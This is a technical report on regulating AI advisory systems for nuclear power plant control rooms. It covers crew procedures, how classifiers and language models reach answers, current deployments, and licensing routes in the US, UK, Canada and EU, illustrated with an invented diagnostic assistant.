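# AI decision support for nuclear plant operators: what must be shown before it is used

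## What AI support in a nuclear control room does, and where it stands

A small crew of licensed operators runs a nuclear power plant's reactor, turbine and cooling systems around the clock from a control room. Computers have long helped these crews by displaying measurements, sorting alarms and, in newer plants, putting written procedures on screens. An operator support system is software that informs or advises the operators but does not act on the plant itself, so the operators still make the decisions. In an artificial intelligence (AI) system, the advice comes from a model trained on data, whereas older systems apply rules written by engineers. An AI system might detect that a pump is drifting from its normal behaviour, identify the fault causing a burst of alarms, or suggest which procedure to open.

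The nuclear industry was wary of the idea at first. Picot's *利用人工智能提高核能生产*, an early article for the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported that generative AI could not yet be used to run a plant because it was new and opaque. Bye (2026) recalls in *AI and Operational Boundaries* that three years earlier hardly anyone spoke of AI and nuclear power together, whereas regulators now discuss the subject openly.

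### The crew, its alarms and its procedures

A typical crew at a pressurised water reactor (the most common type, in which water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators) has four or five people, though titles and numbers differ between countries. A shift manager is responsible for the whole plant. A control room supervisor, who holds a senior licence, directs the response and reads the procedures aloud. Two reactor operators work the panels, often one on the reactor side and one on the turbine side, and report back each reading and action. Many plants add an engineer, called the shift technical advisor in the US, who stands back from the panels and checks the crew's understanding of events. Field operators elsewhere on the site open valves by hand and inspect equipment.

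In an emergency, a protection system shuts the reactor down without needing any of these people to act. It measures pressure, temperature, neutron flux and other quantities through several separate channels. When the readings on enough channels cross a limit, commonly two out of four, the system cuts the current to the magnets that hold the control rods, and the rods fall into the core within a few seconds. Engineers call this a reactor trip. Other automatic logic starts emergency pumps, closes valves and starts diesel generators. Designers usually assume that operators take no action for the first ten minutes in some designs and thirty in others. But the fuel keeps producing heat from radioactive decay, at first about 6 or 7 per cent of full power, and keeping it cool over the following hours and days is largely the crew's job.

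An alarm lights when a measurement crosses a set value. Hundreds of alarms can light within a few minutes of a trip, most of them only because of the trip. Bye notes that this alarm flooding has troubled process industries for decades, and that operators often cope by reading the alarms as a pattern to get an overall picture of the plant.

The crew then follows emergency procedures. Each step gives a check, the expected result, and what to do if that result does not appear. The present form of these procedures owes much to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where the emergency pumps started automatically and the operators, who had misread the state of the plant, throttled them back. The industry afterwards rewrote its procedures around symptoms, so that a crew can protect the core before it knows what has gone wrong. In a common arrangement, the crew opens the same procedure after every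 trip, confirms that the automatic systems have worked, and then goes through checks that lead to the procedure for the particular event. Meanwhile, someone monitors a short list of safety functions, such as core cooling, and calls the crew away from any procedure if one of these functions starts to fail.

An AI adviser that names the event is added to a process designed to work without it, which limits the harm if it gives no answer. A wrong answer can do more harm, because operators can override equipment that started correctly, as they did in 1979.

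### Where software can advise

If a tube breaks inside a steam generator, radioactive water from the reactor circuit leaks into the steam side. Software can help at five points during the event.

AI can first help operators detect a problem. A model that has learned how the plant's measurements normally move together can flag a slow rise in make-up water flow, or a trace of radiation in a steam line, well before either reaches its alarm value. When many alarms arrive at once, software can group those that follow from the reactor trip and highlight the few that do not. It can then diagnose the fault, such as a tube rupture in steam generator B. Using that diagnosis, it can select the procedure for a tube rupture and track the crew's place in it. It can also go further and propose an action, such as closing the steam valve on generator B.

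Mistakes do more harm towards the end of this sequence. A false detection wastes an operator's attention. If the crew accepts a proposal to isolate the wrong steam generator, it loses a healthy one and the leak stays open. The crew also has less of its own work to check the advice against, because a system that proposes an action has already detected the problem, diagnosed it and chosen a response. Filtering has a subtler drawback that follows from Bye's remark about patterns, because it changes the picture that operators have learned to recognise. Researchers study these trade-offs directly. *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, an experimental study of steam generator operations, breaks the operator's work into a ladder of information-processing activities and states of knowledge, and uses the ladder to define levels of automation.

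Bye, who works at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, describes where AI could be used in the control loop, which he defines as the functions, including the human operators, that directly influence the state of the plant in real time. The core of the loop is ordinary automation, such as a controller that holds the level in a tank. Bye cites a case from the chemical industry in which a trained machine-learning controller did this job where a classic controller could not. He thinks a nuclear plant might accept something similar if engineers could limit its inputs and outputs, test it for exactly that use, and keep a back-up safety system behind it. The safety loop, which shuts the plant down, surrounds the automation. The industry has been sceptical of even ordinary digital equipment there, and he judges it unready for AI. The outermost part of the control loop includes the crew, and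 all five kinds of advice belong in that part.

Maintenance planning, design work and searches through old event reports lie outside the loop. Their users are engineers with time to check an answer, and regulation is lighter. The border depends on use, though, and the same software can cross it. Bye's own example is a language model that searches operating experience. While an engineer uses it to improve the plant, he sees no regulatory concern. Connect it to a system that gives operators advice during an event, and it needs the treatment of any other adviser inside the loop. (How regulators sort systems by their importance to safety is a subject in itself.)

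### How a classifier and a language model reach an answer

The trained classifier and the large language model are the two techniques that matter most here. A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of labels. This report uses an invented system, the example assistant, to show how, and all of its numbers are made up.

The example assistant serves the control room of a fictional pressurised water reactor. After a reactor trip, it reads 40 plant signals once a second for two minutes, a total of 4,800 readings. It then names one of eight event types or reports that it cannot identify the event. The event types are an uncomplicated trip, a small coolant leak, a large coolant leak, a steam generator tube rupture, a steam line break, a loss of feedwater, a loss of off-site power and a failed reactor coolant pump. The assistant does not choose procedures or propose actions.

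The tool contains a neural network, which *Past, Present, and Future Applications of AI in the Nuclear Sector* (Dudenhoeffer, 2025) describes as layers of connected nodes, each with weights and a threshold that determine what it passes to the next layer. To train the network, engineers feed in thousands of simulated trips with known causes and compare its output with the correct labels, while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights and thresholds to reduce the error. In use, the trained network converts the 4,800 numbers into eight raw scores. A final calculation raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all eight, so that the final values are positive and add up to one.

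For example, the network might assign 0.71 to a small coolant leak, 0.22 to a tube rupture, and a total of 0.07 to the other six events. If the designers require at least 0.80 before the assistant names an event, it abstains, meaning it reports that it cannot tell which event is occurring. A threshold alone will not catch every error, because the values must add up to one even when the true event is a ninth kind that was not in the training data, and the network may then give a high score to a wrong label. A sound design therefore also tests whether the input resembles the training data.

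A large language model is trained to predict the next word fragment in a huge body of writing. To answer a question, it computes a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Many industrial systems first search approved documents and place the best passages before the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This provides real sources for the answer, but the model can still hallucinate, producing a fluent statement that nothing in the sources supports.

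A procedure step might tell the crew to start a pump if pressure falls below a given value. An operator can memorise that rule and predict what a colleague or a computer following it will do. The classifier and the language model contain no such rules. Each of their answers results from a very large number of weights acting together, and no single weight has a meaning that an instructor could teach. Bye thinks AI might still give the reasons for a conclusion, for instance by pointing to the signals behind it, and a crew could use that kind of explanation. He does not expect AI to explain its inner workings to users.

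Bye also distinguishes the two techniques by their reliability. A machine-learning model can to some extent be treated as ordinary deterministic software, since engineers can check that the same input yields the same output. A language model can hallucinate, so it cannot be fully trusted. Bye writes that 94 per cent accuracy may satisfy an AI engineer, but nuclear process control works with failure rates of around one in a million. He does not say whether he means per hour or per use, and the comparison is harsh on a system that only advises. He also accepts that where conventional systems run in parallel with AI, the safety claim can rest on the conventional systems. The same could hold for advice, provided the crew actually keeps its own way of reaching a diagnosis.

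### Verification, validation and trust

Verification checks that a system was built to its specification. For the example assistant, that includes checking that it reads the right 40 signals in the right units and abstains below 0.80. Validation checks that the system does what it is needed for when its users work with it. The assistant could pass every verification test and still fail validation if crews misread its display or if its answer came too late to help.

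Bye says these demands on the complete system should stay the same whatever technology it uses. He also says regulatory constraints will differ between machine learning and language models. Both can be true if each technology needs different evidence to meet the same standard.

People in the field use the word "trust" for several things. A system's trustworthiness is how far relying on it is justified, while trust is the operator's attitude towards it. Bye points out that engineers often say trust when they mean trustworthiness, and that a user may trust a system that gives wrong answers or distrust one that is always right. Reliance is whether operators follow the advice, check it or set it aside, and it may not match their trust. An operator who doubts the assistant may still follow it at a busy moment, and automation bias, the habit of accepting automated advice too readily, can affect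 people who would call themselves sceptics.

### What plants use at the end of 2026

Most AI in daily use at nuclear plants handles documents and equipment data. A few operator support systems have reached control rooms, but the best-documented ones run on fixed rules and calculations.

The largest programme in the United States is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA). Atomic Canyon (2026), the company behind it, opened it to the whole North American fleet on 18 August after a six-month pilot. Three industry bodies helped to develop it. NIVA has one tool that answers questions in plain language and cites the source records, and another that finds relevant reports of past events. A troubleshooting tool is still in development, with a pilot planned for later in the year. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) adds that NIVA's retrieval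 models were trained on more than 53 million pages of regulatory documents, and that the company installed a related product at the Diablo Canyon plant in California in 2024. According to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), NIVA should help "plant operators" find their way through documents, but in this industry that phrase can mean either the companies that run the plants or the people on shift.

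Nuclearn, a start-up, sells tools that search plant records, speed up government filings and process condition reports, the notes that staff write when they find something wrong. According to a report in the magazine IEEE Spectrum, relayed by IT之家 in *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, nearly all 94 US reactors are being offered AI this year and most are accepting it. The report also gives Nuclearn's own count of more than 65 US partners. Trey Lauderdale, chief executive of Atomic Canyon, says in the same report that nobody wants a machine making decisions that could affect operations, and that he expects humans to stay involved for a very long time.

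At least one AI product is meant for more than paperwork. In July Nuclearn (2026) launched Equipment AI, which combines sensor trends with work history, operator logs and procedures to help staff diagnose equipment faults and manage alarms in real time. The company says that several plants already use it, but names none and gives no error rates. It mentions engineers and plant teams, but does not say whether the output reaches someone who acts on the plant at that moment, which is the deciding factor in Bye's test.

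A South Korean system illustrates the division between rules and trained models. ZDNet Korea's *한수원, 인적오류 ‘제로’ 도전…발전소 운전원지원시스템(TOSS) 본격 운영* reports that in March 2026 the state operator, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, put TOSS, a support system for control room operators, into regular operation at Saeul units 1 and 2. TOSS monitors the plant continuously and alerts operators when the plant no longer meets one of its operating limits, the conditions under which its licence allows it to run. It then guides them through the checks and the response. The company tested TOSS with operations experts and a simulator, then ran a two-month trial, and plans to equip 16 units by 2027. The article describes decision logic but no trained model.

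The same company's generative AI answers staff questions from internal documents. A separate early-warning system serves the national centre that monitors all the company's plants. Dong-Ilbo's *원전 안전도 AI 시대… 세계 첫 생성형 AI 운영* (2026) repeats the company's claim that the early-warning system caught 11 early signs of a shutdown and avoided about 168 billion won in losses. The article gives no count of false alarms, so the 11 detections are hard to judge.

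Russia has gone furthest in giving operators a system described as AI. Its system, SIPO, entered trial operation at unit 6 of the Novovoronezh plant in 2025. RusCable's *На Нововоронежской АЭС заработал уникальный цифровой помощник оператора* (2025) reports that it covers 360 plant systems and about 200 interactive procedures, warns of deviations and forecasts how an event will develop over the next 30 minutes. By May 2026, according to RIA Novosti's *"Росатом" внедряет "умную" систему поддержки операторов АЭС* (2026), the state company Rosatom had it in place at a new unit of the Kursk plant and was installing it at Rooppur in Bangladesh. RusCable calls SIPO artificial intelligence, but Rosatom describes it more modestly as a digital twin (a running computer model of the unit) with set algorithms. The head of Rosatom's automation company classes this as "weak" AI, with machine learning to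 come later. Both reports rely on statements from Rosatom and the plant, and neither gives figures on how often the forecasts are right.

Rosatom uses machine learning to monitor equipment. Kommersant's *Российская система на базе платформы «АтомМайнд» запущена на Нововоронежской АЭС* describes trials at three plants of a system that spots small changes in machinery, estimates their cause and notifies a specialist, who decides what to do. Rosatom also has a platform for building language-model assistants. CNews' *В «Росатоме» разработали решение для создания ИИ-агентов* (2026) lists an assistant for plant operators among its possible uses, but there is no sign that any plant has one. Nuclear Engineering International reports that robots and drones at Sanmen in China help with the duty operator's inspection rounds, which take place outside the control room.

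None of these accounts describes a trained classifier or language model in regular service that diagnoses events for a control room crew. Practice may differ in France, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, which also have reactors and research programmes.

Such systems exist as prototypes and plans. Engineers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States have combined a diagnostic tool named PRO-AID with generative AI to explain faults to operators in clear language; Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* presents it as research. Chang and Zhao (2026), in *New Method Predicts Nuclear Power Plant Operating Parameters*, report on NPP-GPT, a Chinese research model that adapts a language model to forecast plant measurements. In August, Nuclearn (2026) and the simulator maker GSE Solutions announced a collaboration in which Nuclearn will use simulator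 data to build decision support for operators. The most ambitious project goes beyond advice. POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines* describes Idaho National Laboratory's planned demonstration of a reactor that AI runs autonomously.

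## Deciding how strictly the system is regulated

A company that wants to bring one of these prototypes into a working control room must first establish how strictly its regulator will treat it. That determines which engineering standards apply, how much evidence the company must produce, and whether the plant can install the system on its own authority or must wait for permission. Regulators scale these demands to the harm a failure could cause, a practice they call the graded approach. *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, a 2025 technical report from the International Atomic Energy Agency, applies this approach to AI, with strict rules for systems that take part in critical decisions or in control and lighter rules for systems with less direct effects. The report contains expert opinion and is not binding, and the agency's member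 states have not adopted it by consensus.

Few of the binding rules mention AI, so the company has to argue from rules written for pumps, valves and ordinary software. Much of the argument depends on what the crew will do with the system's advice.

### What happens if the advice is wrong

It helps to trace a realistic error to its consequences, assuming at first that nobody notices it. Suppose a tube breaks in steam generator B, but the example assistant reports a small coolant leak. The two events look alike in the first minutes because the reactor circuit loses water and pressure in both. But they require different responses. After a tube rupture, the crew has to isolate the damaged steam generator and lower the pressure in the reactor circuit until water stops flowing through the broken tube. If the crew is slow, reactor water fills the steam generator, and its relief valves can release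 radioactive steam directly into the open air.

The assistant could also make the opposite mistake and call a small leak a tube rupture. A crew that acted on this could isolate a healthy steam generator and lose one of its routes for removing decay heat. If the assistant calls a loss of feedwater an uncomplicated trip, the crew may relax when it should be restoring the water supply. Abstaining would do less harm than any of these errors.

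An AI system can also cause harm indirectly. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the example of a system that analyses maintenance data for a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. This could affect nuclear safety, even though the turbine seems remote from it, because a turbine that gets less maintenance may trip unnecessarily more often. A turbine trip can trip the reactor, and each reactor trip puts a demand on the safety systems. The example assistant could also cause indirect harm. Most reactor trips are uncomplicated, so it would mostly be used during ordinary trips, and a run of false diagnoses during them could distract the supervisor or teach the crew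 to ignore the screen.

The joint paper has no legal force. The three regulators state that it represents neither requirements nor guidance, and that one regulator's acceptance of an AI system would not commit the others. Some press items from 2026 present the paper as new, but it dates from September 2024.

### Whether the crew can check it in time

The regulators sort AI systems into four regions, based on how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without human involvement.

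| | People decide, with help from the AI | The AI decides, with a human supervisor or none |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region three. People can verify the output before acting on it. Example: an aid for designing or maintaining safety systems. | Region four. People may not be able to verify the output in time. Example: AI-optimised control and protection. |
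| **Failure has little or no effect on safety or security** | Region one. Developers may have the most freedom here. | Region two. People have less time to step in, and the model needs upkeep so that it does not degrade. |

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC reserve the term "autonomy" for systems that can respond to situations nobody programmed in advance. They class the automatic reactor trip as automation because it follows fixed rules, even though it acts without people. Regions three and four differ in whether somebody can verify the AI's output within a reasonable period. In region four nobody can, even if verification is possible in principle, so either the AI has to work properly or something more robust has to compensate if it fails.

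The regulators do not assign control room advisers to any region. The figures below for the example assistant are invented. The assistant gives its answer two minutes after the trip, while the crew is still confirming that the automatic systems have worked. The crew reaches its own diagnosis from the procedures at eight minutes and takes its first action specific to the event at ten. It therefore has eight minutes to compare the assistant's answer with its own findings before anything depends on that answer. A wrong answer could still contribute to a release, so region three fits best.

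There are arguments for both neighbouring regions. An owner could argue for region one because the procedures lead to the right response whatever the assistant displays. A sceptic could argue that the system belongs in region four in practice, because automation bias may keep a busy crew from ever making the comparison. The IAEA report supports the sceptic, stating that a person who accepts every recommendation is no longer a backstop. The three regulators also worry that operators will not notice a misbehaving neural network as readily as a faulty logic circuit. An owner arguing for region one would therefore first have to measure whether crews respond correctly whatever the assistant displays.

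The operator's check also needs data from a separate source. If a failed pressure sensor feeds both the assistant and the operator's panel, the two will agree and both will be wrong. If several plants install the same model, they share its weaknesses and can all fail in the same way, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

A placement holds only for the use that the company described. The IAEA report outlines a strategy in which a system starts by making recommendations and gains authority as experience accumulates. Each increase in authority moves the system towards region four, so it has to be classified again.

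CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC discuss a case very close to the example assistant, in which a plant company wants to put AI in the control room to help reactor operators make decisions. No standard covers this specifically. The regulators would think it reasonable to expect the company to find the closest existing standards, regulations and guidance, and then do a gap analysis, a systematic search for places where those documents do not fit the AI. The company then chooses a remedy for each gap.

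Standards for control room displays would cover the example assistant's screen fairly easily, and software standards would cover the code that reads the 40 signals. But nuclear software standards call for tracing each piece of code to a written requirement, and nobody can do that for a single trained weight. To address this gap, the regulators allow either AI-based techniques or conventional systems that the existing standards fully cover. A designer might add a conventional fixed rule that withholds the name "small coolant leak" whenever a steam-line radiation monitor is in alarm. The rule would catch the mistaken diagnosis described above, and an engineer could test it completely.

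The regulators prefer simple technology and warn that AI may needlessly complicate a straightforward system. One reason is that no method exists to quantify how often an AI component will fail, so confidence may have to come from the equipment around the model.

### Which safety class follows

Many countries outside the United States classify control and monitoring functions with IEC 61226, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission. The standard is binding where a regulator or licence requires it. Engineers assign each function to a category, then give the system that performs it a matching class.

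Category A covers functions, such as the reactor trip, that play a principal role in preventing an accident from having unacceptable consequences. It also includes the information operators need for any manual action that the safety analysis relies on to bring the plant under control. Category B functions complement those in category A, for example by keeping the plant safe once it has reached a controlled state. Category C functions, which include some monitoring and alarm functions, have an auxiliary or indirect role. Functions with no safety role belong to none of these categories. The category determines how demanding the software standard is (see the section on verification).

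US rules mainly divide plant equipment into safety-related and non-safety-related. Equipment is safety-related if the plant relies on it during and after design-basis accidents to keep the reactor coolant boundary intact, to shut the reactor down and keep it shut down, or to prevent or limit large releases of radioactivity. The NRC also uses a broader and vaguer term, "important to safety", which covers some non-safety-related equipment.

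The NRC has already regulated a computer that informs operators in an emergency. After Three Mile Island, it required plants to install a safety parameter display system, a screen that brings together the few measurements that best show the state of the plant. The NRC did not require the display to meet the standards for safety-related equipment, but it did require isolation, so that a fault in the display could not disturb the safety systems. It also expected crews to be able to handle an accident with or without the display. Regulators could treat an AI adviser the same way. The comparison is limited, though, because the display leaves operators to interpret the measurements, while the example assistant offers an interpretation.

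By this reasoning, the example assistant is non-safety-related in the US, and under IEC 61226 it belongs in category C or outside the categories. This holds only while the owner claims no safety credit for it. For example, the owner might argue that crews with the assistant will isolate a ruptured steam generator in 15 minutes instead of 25, and use the shorter time in the plant's safety analysis to justify running at higher power. The analysis would then depend on the assistant, so its class would rise and the owner would need evidence of reliability that nobody yet knows how to produce for a neural network.

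The owner has a strong incentive to claim no safety function for the system. This is sensible engineering, but it leaves a gap in the classification, because the categories mainly grade what a system contributes when it works, and an adviser with no credited safety function can still mislead a crew. Even for non-safety systems, the CNSC, the UK ONR and the US NRC consider fault tolerance and software verification important.

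If an AI system is found to be significant for safety, the IAEA report recommends reviewing the classification of the sensors that feed it, because their original class did not account for this use. For the example assistant, an owner would have to review each of the 40 signals individually.

### Whether a US plant needs permission first

For an operating US plant, the binding rule is 10 CFR 50.59 (section 50.59 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations). It allows the plant to change its equipment or procedures without asking the NRC first, provided the change requires no new technical specifications (the operating limits in the licence) and meets none of eight criteria. Otherwise, the plant needs a licence amendment before making the change.

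The first step is to screen the modification. It counts as a change under the rule only if it affects a design function described in the plant's safety analysis report, the way people or equipment perform or control that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. NRC-endorsed industry guidance narrows this to adverse effects. An engineer could argue that the example assistant needs no evaluation beyond screening, since it is a separate screen with a one-way data link and the procedures are unchanged. A reviewer could answer that isolating a ruptured steam generator is a design function that operators carry out by hand, and that the assistant changes how they decide to do it. The industry's guidance on digital changes supports the reviewer, because it directs engineers to consider effects on how operators assess a situation and plan a response.

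If the assistant does go through the full evaluation, the answers might look like this.

| The plant needs an amendment if the change would: | Likely answer for the example assistant | What a reviewer could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident already analysed | No. The assistant runs only after a trip and controls nothing. | Little |
| more than minimally increase the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions | No, if the data link is properly isolated | A faulty link could disturb instrument channels that other systems share. |
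| more than minimally increase the consequences of an accident already analysed | Probably no | Wrong advice could delay isolation after a tube rupture and increase the release. |
| more than minimally increase the consequences of an equipment malfunction already analysed | Probably no | Wrong advice could delay the response to a failed pump or valve. |
| make possible an accident of a different type | No | Little |
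| make possible a malfunction of important equipment with a different result | Uncertain | A misled crew could turn off several pumps that the analysis treats as failing one at a time. |
| exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactivity, such as the fuel cladding | No | The answer depends on how long wrong advice could leave the core short of cooling. |
| depart from a method of evaluation that the safety analysis report describes | No | Nothing, unless the plant also uses the model in its safety analysis |

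In the dispute over a tube rupture, "consequences" means radiation dose. Under the industry guidance, an increase is minimal if it is no more than a tenth of the gap between the calculated dose and the regulatory limit, and if the new dose stays within the NRC's guideline for that event. Suppose the safety analysis report gives 20 millisieverts for a tube rupture, the limit is 250 and the guideline is 25. A tenth of the gap is 23 millisieverts, but the guideline allows an increase of only 5. If every extra minute before isolation adds half a millisievert, the increase stays minimal for delays of up to ten minutes.

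A simulator can test whether crews who receive the wrong diagnosis from the AI still isolate the steam generator within the time the safety analysis assumes. If they do, the plant can defend its conclusion that it doesn't need a license amendment. If they take twelve minutes longer than the analysis assumes, it needs one.

The possibility of a malfunction with a different result is harder to dismiss. For ordinary digital equipment, engineers may argue that such a failure is sufficiently unlikely, citing the quality of the design and years of operation elsewhere. A newly trained model has no operating history. The best defence is probably to show that the procedures would stop a misled crew before it turned off more than one pump, and the accident at Three Mile Island is the obvious reason to test that claim.

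A US plant could probably install the example assistant under 10 CFR 50.59 as an uncredited, isolated display if it first tested how crews respond to wrong advice. The plant makes this decision itself, but NRC inspectors may later disagree. The IAEA report therefore advises companies to approach the regulator early, even when they believe that the AI does not change the licensing basis (the commitments and analyses on which the licence rests).

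According to the IAEA report, retraining should not affect the licensing basis unless it significantly changes what the tool does or its effect on safety. That is reasonable for a small correction. But new weights can improve the model's average result while making it worse at one rare event, so a plant would be wise to repeat the screening for every new version.

#### The proposed changes to the rule

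The NRC is revising most of its regulations under a presidential order of May 2025. Its proposal for reactors, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would amend 10 CFR 50.59 in two ways. A plant could use quantitative risk results to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident or the likelihood of a malfunction. It could also change its methods of evaluation without NRC review if it adopted an acceptable programme for verifying and validating its models and quantifying their uncertainty.

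Neither change would help the example assistant much. The risk results would apply only to frequency and likelihood, but the serious disputes are about consequences and malfunctions with a different result. An owner would also need a failure probability for the AI, which no method can supply, or would have to show that risk would hardly change even if the assistant were always wrong. The freedom over methods matters more to a company that wants to use AI in the safety analysis itself.

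The existing wording still applies for now. The NRC published the proposal on 16 July 2026 and took comments until 31 August. In slides for a public meeting, *Executive Order 14300* (2026), NRC staff estimated that the final rule would come in December 2026 and asked for views on whether the risk-based change works for plants with digital systems. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC's chairman expected the commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

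A plant that needs a licence amendment applies to the NRC. NRC staff review the safety case for the change, and members of the public can request a hearing. New rules set firm deadlines for contested proceedings that the NRC announces on or after 3 December 2026. According to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*, most licence amendments follow a track that usually takes 12 months.

### What the NRC offers on AI so far

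The rules can accommodate an AI adviser, but they contain little guidance on how an applicant can show that one is good enough. The NRC commissioned the Southwest Research Institute to look for such problems in its regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways of meeting the rules, and published the result in October 2024. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the institute considered whether AI could be used within each guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow it, and whether the guide gave enough help in evaluating AI. The institute reviewed more than 500 guides and found potential gaps in 71.

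The institute sorted the gaps into eight groups. Several concern plants that run with fewer people. For example, some guides assume that a technician will carry out a test by hand, and others describe how to keep control room air breathable. The groups relevant to a system that advises operators are software, testing before operation, and the training and human factors of operators whose role may change. The institute judged the software guides adequate for AI but thought they might need supplements.

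Direct conflicts with the regulations themselves were rarer. They arise mainly where a regulation assumes that a person will act. For example, one US rule allows only licensed operators to manipulate a reactor's controls. A system that operated the controls itself would conflict with this rule, but one that only advised the crew would not.

Matt Dennis, a senior data scientist at the NRC, concluded from the study that the current regulations are "fairly flexible enough" to adapt (quoted in Nextgov, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*, 2025). But this flexibility mostly means that the rules do not forbid AI. In September 2025, he reported in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) that without guidance, both applicants and reviewers have difficulty judging whether an application is complete.

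His working group weighed nine options and preferred five. The simplest was a desk guide for NRC staff. A research information letter would pass research findings to the staff, and interim staff guidance would direct reviewers until something permanent replaced it. The other two were a technical report in the NRC's NUREG series and a single regulatory guide for all uses of AI. The group was less in favor of revising the existing guides one by one, relying on AI standards from professional bodies, making no changes, or writing a new regulation.

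The group recommended choosing the form of guidance separately for each subject area, starting with uses that are close to deployment, such as online monitoring and cybersecurity. Its examples did not include advice to control room crews. The group also received the institute's proposals for guidance on data quality, systematic tests that cover rare events, fail-safe design and AI computations. The tests for rare events would matter most for an adviser like the example assistant, because the events it is meant to recognise hardly ever happen.

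The NRC's public page about its work in this field, last updated on 5 November 2026, contains no such guidance. The NRC now writes "super intelligence" there instead of "artificial intelligence". The page still lists the 2024 joint paper and the gap assessment as the main results. An applicant has to rely on early meetings with NRC staff, which Dennis reported had been useful.

### The UK and Canadian routes

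British law sets a goal rather than a list of criteria like the eight in the American rule. A company that runs a nuclear site must reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable and justify how it does so. Standard condition 22 of its site licence requires it to control every modification that may affect safety and to grade each one by its significance. ONR can require its consent before certain modifications go ahead. A company that graded the example assistant as minor could probably install it under the site's own arrangements, but ONR could intervene at any stage.

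In the US, a plant can pass all eight criteria without showing that a change is useful. Under the UK's goal-based approach, a company that adds a possible source of error to the control room has to explain what the plant gains from it. ONR and the UK's Environment Agency reached a similar view after examining two AI applications in a regulatory sandbox, where regulators and companies work through mock safety cases before anyone submits a real one. Their recommendations, summarised in the IAEA report, were to state the benefit clearly, compare it with existing technology and introduce AI in stages. At a workshop in September 2024, US companies asked the NRC to consider running its own sandboxes (Lamb, *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*).

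In Canada, the test is whether a change stays within the licensing basis. If it does, the company can make the change under its own engineering controls, giving CNSC written notice where its licence requires it. A change outside the licensing basis needs the Commission's prior approval. The example assistant would probably stay within the licensing basis while it remained an extra display. It could fall outside if the owner used it to change the staffing or operator response times on which the licence depends.

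All three countries thus regulate an advisory system strictly if it is credited and fairly leniently if it is not. They differ mostly in who must be convinced beforehand, and of what.

### Whether the EU's AI Act applies

Plants in the European Union are also subject to the AI Act, a 2024 law that is not specific to nuclear power. It imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including risk management, data governance, record-keeping and human oversight. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that serves as a safety component in managing and operating critical infrastructure, a category that covers electricity supply. A 2026 amendment postponed the start of the duties for listed uses to 2 December 2027. The Act has no general exemption for civil nuclear plants.

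How strictly the Act regulates an adviser therefore depends on whether it is a safety component. Under the 2024 definition, a component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property. The example assistant could meet the second condition, since a wrong diagnosis might contribute to a release of radioactivity. But the Act's preamble describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people, such as water-pressure monitoring. An owner could argue that the assistant does not directly protect either, because it only advises the crew who operate the plant.

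The Act has a further exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they carry out only a narrow procedural task or do preparatory work for a human assessment. The owner might try to use this exception, but the example assistant names the accident, which is a large part of what the crew has to decide. It is safer to read the Act as covering the assistant, though a regulator or court could decide otherwise.

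An owner's arguments also have to be consistent with each other. To keep the assistant out of the high-risk category, the owner would argue that it has no safety function and that its errors endanger nobody. But if a nuclear regulator asks why the control room needs the assistant, the natural answer is that it makes the plant safer.

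## Defining the task, the operating envelope and the data

An owner can avoid that contradiction by writing down exactly what the assistant is for before anyone builds it. The statement has to be specific enough for a tester to prove it wrong. For example, a tester with a stopwatch can check the claim that "the assistant displays an answer within 130 seconds of a reactor trip", but no test can refute the claim that "the assistant improves the crew's awareness of the plant". Owners rely mostly on non-binding advice and ordinary engineering practice for this step.

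### Who reads the advice, and when

A concept of operations describes how people will use a system. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest that it cover the capability the AI provides, the functions the AI takes over from people, any new tasks it creates for them, how they interact with it and whether they can intervene.

For the example assistant, the owner might write the following. Only the shift technical advisor can see the assistant's screen. The answer appears two minutes after the trip, but the advisor withholds it until the supervisor has reached a diagnosis from the procedures, at about eight minutes. If the two diagnoses agree, the crew carries on. If they differ, the advisor says so, and the supervisor has the operators repeat the check that distinguishes the two events, such as reading the radiation monitors on the steam lines. If the assistant abstains or fails, the crew does what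 it would do without one.

Holding the answer back keeps the crew's diagnosis independent but loses the assistant's six-minute lead. An owner who wants those six minutes would let the advisor speak at once, and would then need much better evidence of how a wrong answer affects a crew. Monitoring the assistant also adds work for the advisor, who is supposed to stand back and watch the whole plant. The three regulators ask designers to count the monitoring work that a machine creates for people.

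The owner can then turn each sentence of the description into a requirement with a number or a clear condition in it.

| Concept of operations | Requirement | Test that could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is ready before the crew's own diagnosis. | The screen shows a diagnosis or an abstention within 130 seconds of the trip. | Replay recorded and simulated trips and time the display. |
| The answer helps to tell a tube rupture from a small leak. | The assistant reports a small leak in at most 1 in 200 tube ruptures inside the operating envelope. | Run the finished model on simulated ruptures that it has never met. |
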